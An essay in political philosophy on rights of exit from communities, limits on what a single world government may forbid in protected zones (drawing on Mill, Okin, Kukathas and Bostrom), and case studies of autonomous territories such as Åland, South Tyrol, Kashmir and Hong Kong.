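International law lets almost anyone emigrate for any reason, but it recognises a right to secede unilaterally only in cases of colonial rule. Sam (2023), in *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, argues that the two acts are too similar to be treated so differently. The rich can use either one to escape their duties to poorer compatriots or to avoid repaying what the state spent on their education, and they can threaten either one to get their way in politics. Secessionists, unlike emigrants, take land, but Sam replies that a country can lose more when skilled people and capital leave, since Japan and Israel became rich with little land or few natural resources.

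Sam gives emigrants a somewhat stronger right than secessionists, because emigrants usually leave to join another society, while secessionists mainly want to be rid of one. Sam therefore proposes that a state that respects human rights may tax its emigrants' worldwide income if their departure would otherwise cause it great and unjust losses. It may restrict departure only if taxation doesn't work. Sam hopes that limiting this power to such states would give other governments a reason to improve.

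Restricting departure is a dangerous remedy because a government could invent losses to keep its critics at home. Sam includes it mainly because a state has trouble collecting taxes from people who live abroad, and the threat of restrictions would push the countries where they settle to help collect them. A single government could collect the tax wherever people lived, so this reason for restricting departure would not apply.

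Sam would also tax people who leave for money before those who leave for political or cultural reasons. That would normally spare someone fleeing a harsh sect from the tax, although officials would have to judge her motives. Sam notes that officials already make similar judgements about conscientious objectors and about people who may have married for a residence permit.

### Okin and Kukathas on the bare right

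Kukathas, who describes a free society as an archipelago of communities, holds that members are free to leave as long as nobody stops them, even if they lose a great deal by leaving. Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need this right are the least able to use it. Girls in many traditional groups get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and grow up expecting to depend on a husband. Such a woman may have no income of her own and may never have considered leaving possible. Because she can't plausibly threaten to leave, she also has less influence over the group's rules than a man who can.

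In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Okin describes the elderly leader of a small, polygamous Jewish community in Yemen, who told a journalist that the men would lose control of their daughters, wives and sisters if the group moved to Israel. He evidently thought that the women obeyed partly because they had no alternative nearby.

Other obstacles to leaving are emotional. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas 2012) begins with an 1899 letter by Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who felt able to break with the old traditions, but not with "the love I have for those who gave me life". No government could remove that obstacle, and none should try. People may also follow a tradition after thinking hard about it. *Varied Moral World* (Parekh) describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school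 how they wished to be treated.

Okin correctly argues that a bare right to leave is not enough, because poverty, ignorance and fear also keep people in place, and governments can do something about all three. The UN Human Rights Committee already goes further by requiring states to protect freedom of movement against private interference, and it does not allow a woman's choice of where to live to depend on a relative's decision. But Kukathas's distrust of a state strong enough to reform every community has more force in a closed world, where nobody could escape that state. A common government therefore has a reason to prefer helping individuals leave their communities over remaking those communities.

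### Five conditions

Before a person can use a right to leave, at least five things have to be in place:

- a territory that has to admit her
- the means to travel and start again
- knowledge of the alternatives
- safety from reprisal
- protection for children

A right of admission has to belong to each person separately. Okin recounts that in the 1980s France quietly let immigrants bring in more than one wife. It later decided to recognise only one wife in each family and to treat the other marriages as void, which left those wives and their children in a precarious position. A woman whose right to live somewhere depends on her marriage can lose that right if she leaves her husband or if the government stops recognising the marriage.

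The Canadian case *Hofer v. Hofer* shows why people need resources of their own to be able to leave. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all their property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of its assets. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them, because they had accepted rules under which the property belonged to the colony. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought members could hardly be free to change their religion if they would lose everything they had worked for.

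Pigeon's objection is strong, but a right to a share could damage the colony. Suppose 100 members own land and machinery worth $10 million, and 30 of them leave with $100,000 each. If the colony has to sell quickly at 80 per cent of the property's value, it must sell $3.75 million worth to raise the $3 million. The remaining 70 members would have about $89,000 each. If public funds paid for people to start again, members could leave without breaking up the colony.

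*Wisconsin v. Yoder* raised the question of whether children brought up in a religious community would know enough to live outside it. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three Amish fathers took theirs out after the eighth grade, and a court fined each of them five dollars. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. The state had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. The Court called this speculative and thought that their practical training and habits of hard work would serve them well. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court was deciding the children's future without hearing from most of them, when a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

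The Court may have been right that the young people would find work. They could still lack the schooling to become nurses or engineers, and might not know enough about such jobs to want them. Although the Amish let people decide as young adults whether to be baptised, by then they have trained only for Amish life. Free schooling for anyone who leaves, at any age, would help with the training without forcing Amish teenagers to stay in school, but it would not help those who never learn that it exists.

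People also need to be able to ask about leaving without suffering for it. The Human Rights Committee has found that governments punish applicants by intimidating or arresting them, having them fired and expelling their children from school. A community that controls its members' work and housing can do much the same. Members therefore need a way to apply privately to someone outside the community, and relatives who stay behind need protection too. Shunning is harder to deal with. The Amish avoid baptised members who leave, and although a government can prevent violence and threats, it cannot make relatives eat with someone who has left.

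Parents may be unable to leave a community if leaving means losing their children. Okin observes that religious and cultural groups often care especially about the law of marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. If a community's rules give the children to whichever parent stays, many mothers will stay. A court outside the community should decide custody according to the child's interests. It should not automatically favour the parent who leaves, since the child may have good reasons to want to remain with grandparents and friends.

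### The duties of a single government

In a unified order, the common government would have to provide a default territory, a place under its own rules where anyone may live without a community's acceptance. Alexander's capital city is one version. By Sharp's standard it would have to be a decent place, and preferably there would be several, so that a farmer who spoke only German would not have to start again in a foreign-language city. A single government could provide this much more easily than today's states can. There would be no foreign countries to refuse anyone, the government could make every person a citizen, and it could spread the cost over all taxpayers instead of leaving it to whichever country was nearest.

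The right to enter the default territory should not become a right to settle everywhere. Under article 12, people may normally move to any part of a state, including any part of a federation, and in a unified order every community would be part of the same state. If one in every 100,000 of the world's eight billion people moved to a beautiful valley with 10,000 inhabitants, 80,000 people would arrive. The Human Rights Committee accepts that states may sometimes limit settlement in areas where indigenous peoples or minorities live. A world of protected communities would need that exception far more often, and the more communities refused newcomers, the better the default territory would have to be.

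Support would have to be portable, so that a person kept her pension, health care and right to education when she moved. A single government could arrange this without negotiating with foreign ministries over every pension and diploma. Sharp distinguishes the burdens of losing what one leaves behind, making the move and adapting to a new place. A right to return would help with the first, paid fares with the second and language lessons with the third. In a colony that shares everything, the government might have to hold a member's starting money in her name until she left, because other members would otherwise expect her to hand it over.

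The government would also have to offer everyone a real chance to leave at 18. Each person could meet an adviser from outside the community, without her parents present, and learn where she could live and what support she would get. The offer would have to stay open for life, since people can lose their faith at any age. Children in danger would need somewhere to go before they turn 18.

Providing honest information would be harder for a single government than for today's states. Other communities could send their own advisers to describe how they live, which would make it harder for the government to favour the communities it liked. But no adviser would have lived under a different common government.

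Protecting people from reprisal would also be harder if the government were the one retaliating. Someone whose own country refuses her a passport may still get papers from another, but a world government could strand a critic by cancelling one document. Moving to the default territory would be safer if it required no document. The Human Rights Committee already objects when states require people to get a permit to travel within their own country, and under a world government all travel would be internal.

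## What the common order may forbid inside a protected zone

If the common government made all the laws that mattered, moving to another community would not give people a different way to live. Some communities would therefore need a promise that the government will not interfere beyond stated limits. The fewer things it may forbid in such a protected zone, the more the zone can differ from everywhere else, but the more easily people there can harm one another or the rest of the world. If the government could forbid nothing, people there could breed a plague or lock up their daughters.

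### Mill and the Mormons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered whether outsiders could stop polygamy among the Mormons in Utah, who had fled to the desert after a mob killed their founder. One writer had proposed a "civilizade" to end the practice. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he thought oppressed half the community. But the Mormons had already left the places where people objected to them, and he could see no principle except tyranny for preventing them from living under their own laws, as long as they attacked no other nation and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to the dissatisfied.

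Mill's minimal rule for a protected zone is that it must not attack outsiders and must let people leave. He adds that outsiders should not step in "so long as the sufferers by the bad law do not invoke assistance". Until then, outsiders may send missionaries to argue against the practice. He does not explain how many sufferers have to ask for help, or what outsiders may then do.

Mill wrote as though the Mormons were a distant foreign nation, but Utah belonged to the United States. Congress banned polygamy there in 1862, and the church's leaders renounced it in 1890 under federal pressure. A singleton would have at least as much power over every zone as Congress had over Utah. Unlike Mill's civilising writer, it could also correctly argue that the wives in a polygamous zone were its own citizens and therefore its concern. But everything else that happens in a zone would also be its concern,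 so this argument does not help to decide where interference should stop.

The Mormons of the 1850s could have attacked another nation only with an army, which its victims would have seen coming. With later technology, a few people might do far more damage without warning.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world, and someone would have destroyed a city.

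Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

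Some evidence supports taking the danger seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity, and that AI may increase that advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that some future weapons will be much easier to build than to defend against.

Suppose one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. A zone of 20 million people would then contain more than 20 of them. Somebody would have to catch them before they acted, in every territory on Earth. Bostrom says a state that refused to do this because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it were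 admirable in other ways. A protected zone that kept out all inspectors would be in the same position.

The number of zones matters too. In an invented example, each of 1,000 zones has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. One such zone would cause a catastrophe about once in 10,000 years, which its residents might consider acceptable. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 zones causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5 per cent. Over ten years it is about 63 per cent. Every zone would have to be about ten times safer to bring the total yearly chance below 1 per cent.

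On the same figures, ten uninspected zones would create a combined risk of 0.1 per cent a year, provided inspection made all the others safe. A common order could therefore perhaps exempt a few zones at an acceptable risk, but not all of them. Even a few exemptions may be too dangerous, because people can move freely between zones, and anyone planning a plague would have good reason to move to an exempt one.

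### How much policing the danger justifies

Some dangers can be controlled with much less intrusion than others. Carbon emissions take years to accumulate, so a common government could measure a zone's total and fine it afterwards, without knowing which household burned the coal. A pathogen has to be stopped before anyone releases it, but even here Bostrom suggests some fairly limited measures, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs the equipment. A zone could buy from them without letting inspectors into its homes.

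At the other extreme, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom uses the example to illustrate intense surveillance and does not recommend it overall. Under such a system, no zone could hide a fugitive from the common government.

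Bostrom stresses that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and the power to prevent disasters that would devastate civilisation. It does not support making communities cooperate on other things. Both parts of this restriction are needed, since condemnation alone would be a bad test. Mill observes that a Muslim majority might sincerely find pork revolting and ban it for everyone. Nearly any small sect will have some custom that 99 per cent of humanity dislikes.

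Heavy policing might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would like to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel cannot show how common such people are, but the worry is reasonable. If surveillance halved each plotter's chance of success but doubled the number of plotters, the expected number of successful plots would stay the same.

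Ćirković also describes a fictional alternative to watching people, the "tech locks" in Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes*. These keep each community's technology at a level that suits its way of life, so villagers can crossbreed maize but not splice genes. A zone that wanted a simple life might gladly accept such locks in exchange for being left alone, but they would be no use to a zone whose people wanted to do advanced biology in their own way.

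### People who cannot leave

Mill's rule relies on dissatisfied people being able to leave, which a small child cannot do. Andrew Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of Kukathas, proposes minimal regulation for such cases. For instance, if a sect refuses medical treatment, the state should step in for children and others who cannot make an informed choice, and it should remove a child whose parents fall below minimal standards of care. Norton warns that without either regulation or effective exit rights, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes.

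Liberals disagree about how much more to require. According to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, those who care most about personal autonomy want the state to act when a group limits women's careers or discriminates against gay people, while those who care most about toleration tend to agree with Kukathas that freedom to leave is enough. The two sides also tend to disagree about schooling cases such as *Yoder*. But even the tolerant side has reason to protect a child's life and health until she is old enough to leave, and to make sure she knows she can.

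Cohen argues in *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders* that a liberal state should tolerate a person's autonomous choice to become a slave or to have a lobotomy. Mill's condition is stricter about slavery, because a zone could not hold a slave to her contract once she wanted to leave. But being free to leave would not undo a lobotomy, so any protection would have to come before the operation, perhaps from an outsider who checked that the person really wanted it.

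Some writers think computers may one day contain minds that can suffer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest very tentatively that society would then have to monitor privately owned computers, because people could otherwise create such minds, imprison them, copy them and mistreat them in secret. They compare this monitoring to child protection services. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that there could be billions or even trillions of victims if people wrongly assumed that these systems felt nothing. A zone the size of a warehouse might then contain more victims than there were people in the rest of the world, so the common government could not ignore a zone just because it was small.

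A right to leave is of little use to a mind that cannot move itself to another computer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to refuse tasks for good reasons and to express a wish to leave their circumstances. But a manufacturer might build a mind that never had that wish, and Mill's idea of waiting until the sufferers ask for help would not protect it. For the same reason, Bostrom and Shulman would avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

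The common order could still keep its demands fairly narrow. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes between protecting digital minds against pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction and letting them own property, make contracts or vote. The common order could insist on the protection and leave votes and property to each zone. But people disagree about which systems can suffer, so an official who wanted to search a zone's computers could nearly always claim that something in them might be sentient.

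### How inspection becomes control

Enforcing any of these prohibitions requires inspection. An inspector looking for germs in a freezer may also notice banned pamphlets on the table. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that authoritarian governments have cited national security to suppress research on pollution, state violence and human rights abuses. It recommends keeping such powers narrow and admitting international observers. Under a single government there would be no other countries to send observers, so the observers would have to come from other zones.

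Bostrom grants that building a surveillance system to switch on only in an emergency would still amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use the system that way. He suggests reducing the risk by designing the system to work only with permission from several independent parties and to show officials only the information they need.

Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. This would largely solve the problem of the pamphlets, provided the zone could confirm that the inspector was running the published code. But the inspector would keep only legal activity private. If the common government made sedition a crime, the inspector would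 report the pamphlets too. Bostrom and Shulman mention that once most of life took place in computers, inspectors might be used to enforce minimum wage laws, gambling laws and drug prohibitions there.

### Lists, judges and general clauses

How much freedom a zone has therefore depends on how its charter defines what the common government may forbid. One option is a closed list, with everything else left to the zone. It might prohibit:

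- attacking other communities, or making anything that could kill outsiders on a massive scale
- preventing people from leaving, or punishing them for trying
- endangering children's lives or health, or hiding from them how to leave
- causing severe and pointless suffering to any being that can feel it

Another option is a general clause, for example one that forbids any practice that seriously harms society or offends human dignity.

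Scott Alexander draws a similar contrast in the essay reprinted by Slate Star Codex Abridged. A strict harm principle lets a government act only against violence and theft, while a loose one also lets it act against indirect harms to the moral fabric of society. He thinks the loose principle revives the old, endless arguments over how other people should live, because nearly anyone can claim that a practice they dislike does indirect harm. For example, one person may say that gay marriage spreads disease, and another that religious schools produce hate crimes.

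The secretary of a campaign to ban alcohol claimed that the sale of strong drink violated his "social rights", including his right to security, because drinking causes disorder. Mill replied of this principle that "there is no violation of liberty which it would not justify". A general clause allowing the common government to forbid harm to society could likewise justify any restriction on a zone. A zone with low taxes harms others by attracting their businesses. A zone whose people are visibly happier harms the common government by making it look bad, but allowing that comparison is one of the main reasons for having the zone.

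A general clause could also prevent people from finding out what they are missing. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that a majority will ban the very best things in life. It compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on some of the best goods money can buy. People can use a protected zone to test whether the majority is wrong, but only if the majority's bans don't apply there.

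The best argument for a general clause is that nobody can list dangers that do not exist yet. A list from 1900 would have omitted nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and Bostrom thinks a new threat might leave only hours or days to respond. But the charter could list prohibited results instead of devices. A ban on making anything that could kill a million outsiders would cover weapons nobody has thought of, but not marriage customs. The charter could also allow emergency additions that lapse after a few months unless the zones agree to renew them.

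A closed list of powers can also expand through interpretation. The essay *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* praises the original United States constitution for limiting the federal government to the powers it listed, and complains that Franklin Roosevelt violated this limit. One of the listed powers was to regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered wheat an Ohio farmer had grown for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market.

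The calculation about the 1,000 zones uses the same reasoning, adding up effects that are tiny one by one. That is a good reason to act when the total is a global catastrophe, but applying it to a change in the price of wheat turns a short list into a general clause. Each item on the list therefore needs a threshold, so that small harms do not count just because there are many of them.

The same essay argues that the more urgent a global danger is, the narrower the mandate of the body that deals with it should be. It predicts that if activists used the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote feminism in Iran, Iran would get nuclear weapons and would not become feminist. This is a guess, but the reasoning is sensible, because people who expect inspectors to look only for pathogens have less reason to keep them out.

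Either kind of rule needs an independent judge, because otherwise the common government would decide for itself what counted as an attack. But a judge can do much more with a list. She can call for evidence that a weapon could kill a million people, and turn inspectors away if they have none. When she has to decide whether polygamy offends human dignity, she has little to go on except her own moral views, which she probably acquired under the common government.

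Suppose a zone of 50,000 people practises polygamy, teaches that the common government is illegitimate and runs a biology laboratory. Under a closed list with an independent judge, inspectors could examine the laboratory, and outsiders could check that the children were safe and that the wives could leave. The marriages and the teaching would continue. Under a general clause, the government could end both, and a judge would have no firm basis for stopping it. The closed list leaves a real alternative to life under the common government's laws, but the zone remains subject to that government's power, because a zone that may not build weapons of mass killing has no means of resisting if the government ignores the list.

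## Autonomous territories and indigenous self-government: what protected them and what failed

Many governments have promised a territory self-government while keeping an army that could easily end that self-government. Finland has kept such a promise to the Åland Islands for more than a century, but Ethiopia broke its promise to Eritrea after ten years.

| Territory | Origin of its autonomy | Main powers | Who could change the terms | Who outside could object | Position in 2025–2026 |
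|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland (Finland) | League of Nations decision, 1921 | Schools, health, local policing | Both parliaments together | The League until 1946, and Sweden | Self-governing, with reform stalled |
| South Tyrol (Italy) | Agreement with Austria, 1946 | Schools, language, local economy | Italy's parliament, since 2026 with a limited local veto | Austria | Self-governing, with wider powers |
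| Greenland (Denmark) | Danish Acts of 1978 and 2009 | Nearly all domestic matters | Formally, Denmark's parliament | Nobody with a treaty right | Self-governing, under American pressure |
| Guna Yala (Panama) | Revolt of 1925 | Land, customs, local government | Panama's legislature | The United States in 1925 | Self-governing |
| Eritrea (Ethiopia) | UN resolution, 1950 | Own legislature, police and taxes | Not Ethiopia alone | The United Nations | Independent since 1993 |
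| Kosovo (Serbia) | Yugoslav constitution, 1974 | Nearly those of a republic | Serbia, with Kosovo's consent | Nobody with a treaty right | Independent, but not recognised by Serbia |
| Jammu and Kashmir (India) | Accession of 1947 | At first, all but defence, foreign affairs and communications | India's president, with a local assembly | Pakistan and the UN Security Council | Under closer central control |
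| Hong Kong (China) | Treaty with Britain, 1984 | Courts, police, currency, trade | China's legislature | Britain | Little autonomy left in politics |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so counting the successes and failures would prove little. They are more useful for showing how promises of autonomy lasted or failed.

### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands between Sweden and Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders campaigned to join Sweden. *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* (Jansson 2020) reports that by 1919 more than 9,000 of the roughly 20,000 inhabitants had signed in favour. Finland offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused it. A commission of the League of Nations heard their demand for a plebiscite, but in 1921 the League's Council gave Finland sovereignty without one. The islanders received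 autonomy instead, and in return for sovereignty Finland had to protect their language, customs and ownership of land.

The League of Nations was to guarantee Åland's autonomy. If Åland's parliament thought Finland was breaking the terms, it could complain to the League's Council, but only through the Finnish government. It never did, although it had reasons to. Spiliopoulou Åkermark (2025) reports in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* that in 1924 alone, Finland's president rejected 30 of the 62 bills that reached him from Åland. Jansson thinks the islanders expected to lose any appeal.

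The League dissolved in 1946 and the UN did not take over its role. Finland repealed the right of complaint in 1951, under pressure from the Soviet Union, which wanted no other country involved in Finnish affairs. Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantees "frozen". She also quotes Alarik Häggblom, who believed that the guarantees had helped to normalise relations simply by existing, because the Ålanders "dared to believe" that their future in Finland was secure.

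Åland's remaining protection is in Finnish law. According to the Finlex translation of the *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), Finland's parliament can amend or repeal the Act only by following the procedure for changing the constitution, and only if Åland's parliament approves by two thirds of the votes cast. Åland makes its own laws on education, health care, the environment and many other matters. Finland's president can annul one of these laws only if it exceeds Åland's powers or affects the security of the state, and must first ask the Supreme Court for an opinion.

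The Act also limits the rights of people who move to Åland from elsewhere in Finland. Finnish citizens may settle there, but they normally need five years' residence and adequate Swedish before they can vote for its parliament or buy land without restriction. Without these limits, a small community might lose its language to newcomers even if no government broke a promise.

Åland's veto stops Finland from changing the terms alone, but Finland can also refuse changes that Åland wants. In June 2026 a Finnish working group published a draft of a modernised Act (Oikeusministeriö, *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen*, 2026). In October Åland's premier, Katrin Sjögren, announced that there would be no full revision because the Finnish side lacked the will (Nya Åland, *Nya självstyrelselagen skjuts på framtiden*). She later called this a hard blow (Smeds, 2026, in *Lantrådet*).

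Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Finland's government to let the state expropriate property in Åland on grounds of national security. Finland wants this change quickly, but the amendment needs the approval of Åland's parliament, and each expropriation would need the consent of Åland's government. One would expect a central government to be least patient about security, so this is better evidence that the veto works than decades in which nobody challenged it.

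Jansson attributes the survival of Åland's autonomy more to Finland's respect for law and its international obligations, Sweden's restraint, and the Soviet Union's refusal to let anyone fortify the islands than to the League's design. The League's settlement was one of four territorial autonomies set up for minorities after the First World War. The other three, in Danzig, Memel and Ruthenia, did not outlast the League. Germany used German minorities abroad for its own expansion, and Jansson thinks Åland's autonomy would probably have collapsed if Sweden had acted similarly. A neighbouring state that speaks up for a minority can therefore also make the central government fear that minority.

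### South Tyrol

Austria has been a more active guarantor than Sweden. Italy took South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking region, from Austria after the First World War, and Mussolini's government removed German from its schools. In 1946 the two countries agreed that Italy would grant the region self-government. Italy instead placed it in a larger region with an Italian-speaking majority. Austria took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 1960. After long negotiations and a bombing campaign by separatists, Italy granted South Tyrol a much stronger autonomy statute in 1972. Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992.

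South Tyrol's autonomy then shrank, although no one repealed it. From the early 2000s, Italy's Constitutional Court interpreted the central government's powers more broadly and the province's more narrowly. A region can lose a great deal of autonomy this way because no single judgment appears to break the state's commitment.

In 2026 Italy reversed much of the loss with a constitutional law that took effect on 23 June, as Südtirol News reported in *Am 23. Juni tritt die Reform des Autonomiestatuts in Kraft* (2026). According to the regional news site stol.it, the law restores powers that the region had lost through court rulings and requires the consent of South Tyrol's parliament for future changes to the region's autonomy statute. It also adds the German name "Südtirol" wherever the statute names the region (Senato della Repubblica, *Modifiche allo statuto speciale per il Trentino-Alto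 Adige/Südtirol*, 2026).

That consent is not always required. While the law was still a draft, South Tyrol's governor, Arno Kompatscher, told stol.it that Italy's parliament could proceed without it by an absolute majority, as long as it preserved the existing standards of autonomy. The Constitutional Court, whose judgments caused the original problem, would presumably decide whether a change lowers those standards.

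Austria played a modest part in this. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, wrote to the Austrian chancellor in March 2026 to notify him of the planned change (Bundeskanzleramt's *Südtirol; Notenwechsel mit Italien betreffend eine geplante Revision des Autonomiestatuts*, 2026). A report to the Austrian Parliament (2026) describes regular informal talks between South Tyrol's leaders and the Austrian government. Kompatscher also said that the draft refers to the standards on which Austria based its 1992 declaration, so the loss could be measured against the 1992 standards. Domestic politics mattered too, since South Tyrol's largest party had entered a coalition with Meloni's party partly to obtain the reform.

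### Greenland and Guna Yala

Denmark ruled Greenland as a colony until 1953, when it made the island part of the kingdom without holding a referendum there. It granted home rule in 1979 and wider self-government in 2009. The 2009 Act recognises the Greenlanders as a people with a right of self-determination under international law. If they decide on independence, the two governments negotiate an agreement, which then needs a referendum in Greenland and the consent of both parliaments, so Denmark keeps a legal veto. Greenland also depends on a Danish grant for roughly half of its government's budget, so leaving would be hard even if Denmark agreed.

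In recent years Greenland has needed protection from an outside power more than from Denmark. President Donald Trump wants the United States to own the island, and in January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. He withdrew the threat later that month. Greenland's premier, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said that if he had to choose between the two countries at that moment, he would choose Denmark. Under a singleton, no foreign power could try to take Greenland. But Greenland would also lose its foreign allies, some of which sent soldiers to the island that January as a show of support.

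The Guna, an indigenous people on Panama's Caribbean coast, won their autonomy by rebelling. Panama's government had sent police to their islands and tried to suppress the women's traditional dress and other customs. In February 1925 the Guna attacked the police and declared independence. An American warship arrived, American officials mediated, and the Guna accepted Panama's sovereignty in exchange for respect for their customs. Panama recognised their territory as a reserve in 1938 and the authority of their general congress in a law of 1953. The community owns the land, and nobody may sell it to outsiders.

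The Guna celebrated the revolt's centenary in 2025 and still govern themselves. The sea is now the most urgent threat to some of their islands, and in 2024 about 300 families from one of them began moving to a new settlement on the mainland. Guna autonomy has lasted without a treaty, a veto in Panama's legislature or, after 1925, a formal guarantee from the United States. This is probably partly because the Guna are united and well organised, and because Panama had little to gain for most of the century by ruling them directly, though a copper discovery on their land could change that.

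### Four governments that took autonomy back

Kosovo had a veto much like Åland's. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution made it an autonomous province of Serbia with its own assembly, courts and police, and Serbia could not reduce the province's powers without the assembly's consent. In March 1989 the assembly gave that consent, with tanks and police outside the building. Serbia dissolved the assembly in 1990. Serbia could reduce Kosovo's powers without breaking the consent rule because deputies who feared the army could be pressured into voting for the change.

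India ended Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy without asking for the state's consent. Its Hindu ruler had joined the state to India in 1947, and article 370 of the Indian constitution gave it a special status. The president could end this status only on the recommendation of the state's constituent assembly, which had dissolved in 1957. In August 2019 a presidential order reinterpreted "constituent assembly" to mean the state's legislature. The state had no sitting legislature either, because the central government was ruling it directly, so India's parliament made the recommendation instead.

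India's Supreme Court upheld the outcome in 2023. It rejected the reinterpretation of the text but held that the president could have acted without any recommendation. Voters elected a local government in 2024, but an official appointed by Delhi kept control of the police and public order, and the central government had still not restored full statehood at the end of 2025. Pakistan, which also claims Kashmir, protested, but this did not restore the region's autonomy. Its claim has also brought Kashmiris considerable danger. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in April 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days.

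Eritrea's autonomy had a guarantor, the UN. In 1950 the General Assembly decided to federate Eritrea, a former Italian colony, with Ethiopia. Eritrea was to have its own legislature, courts and taxes, while Ethiopia handled defence, foreign affairs and currency. The UN's commissioner reported that if anyone violated the settlement, the General Assembly could take up the matter again. Emperor Haile Selassie reduced Eritrea's powers step by step and abolished the federation in November 1962, with his troops in the Eritrean capital. Historians disagree about whether the Eritrean assembly voted on it. The UN did nothing. Eritreans fought a thirty-year war and became independent in 1993, but independence did not bring them self-government. They have not had a national election since, and many need their government's permission to leave the country.

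In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own laws, courts and way of life for 50 years after China took over the territory in 1997. The treaty named no court where Britain could take a dispute. China's legislature also kept the power to amend Hong Kong's Basic Law, and its standing committee had the final say on what that law meant. In 2020 the committee imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. In 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in that legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. By December 2025, when a court convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai and the Democratic Party voted to dissolve itself, almost no organised opposition remained.

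Britain declared that China was breaking the treaty but could not make China stop. Since January 2021, Britain has instead offered refuge through visas for Hong Kong residents with a special British status, and more than 150,000 have moved.

### What happens after autonomy is lost

Revoking autonomy sometimes has serious consequences for governments. The best-known evidence is *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, by the political scientists Siroky and Cuffe. Earlier studies compared groups that had autonomy with all those that did not, and reached conflicting results. Siroky and Cuffe separated groups that had lost autonomy from those that had never had it. They looked for sustained separatist movements among 324 ethnic groups in about 100 countries, at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000.

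In a simple comparison, Siroky and Cuffe found that groups that had lost autonomy were 75 per cent more likely to be separatist than groups that still had it. Groups that still had autonomy were almost twice as likely to be separatist as groups that had never had it. The link between lost autonomy and separatism remained after the researchers controlled for regime type, national wealth, the presence of oil and several other factors.

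Siroky and Cuffe explain separatism by motive and capacity. A group that has never governed itself often lacks leaders and organisations, while a group that still governs itself has something to lose. When a government revokes autonomy, it creates a grievance and gives people a reason to distrust any new offer, but the politicians and networks that grew up under self-government remain. In southern Sudan, the government broke up the autonomous region and seized oil fields in the early 1980s. According to Siroky and Cuffe, about three times as many people died in the war that followed as in the one before autonomy, and the south eventually became independent.

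The causation could partly run the other way, as Siroky and Cuffe acknowledge, since a government may revoke autonomy because it sees a separatist movement growing. They coded the loss of autonomy before the separatism, compared matched groups and used other statistical checks, but nobody can assign autonomy to groups at random. Some of their coding is also debatable. For example, they count Tibet as having lost its autonomy in 1949, though they describe it as an independent country before the Chinese takeover.

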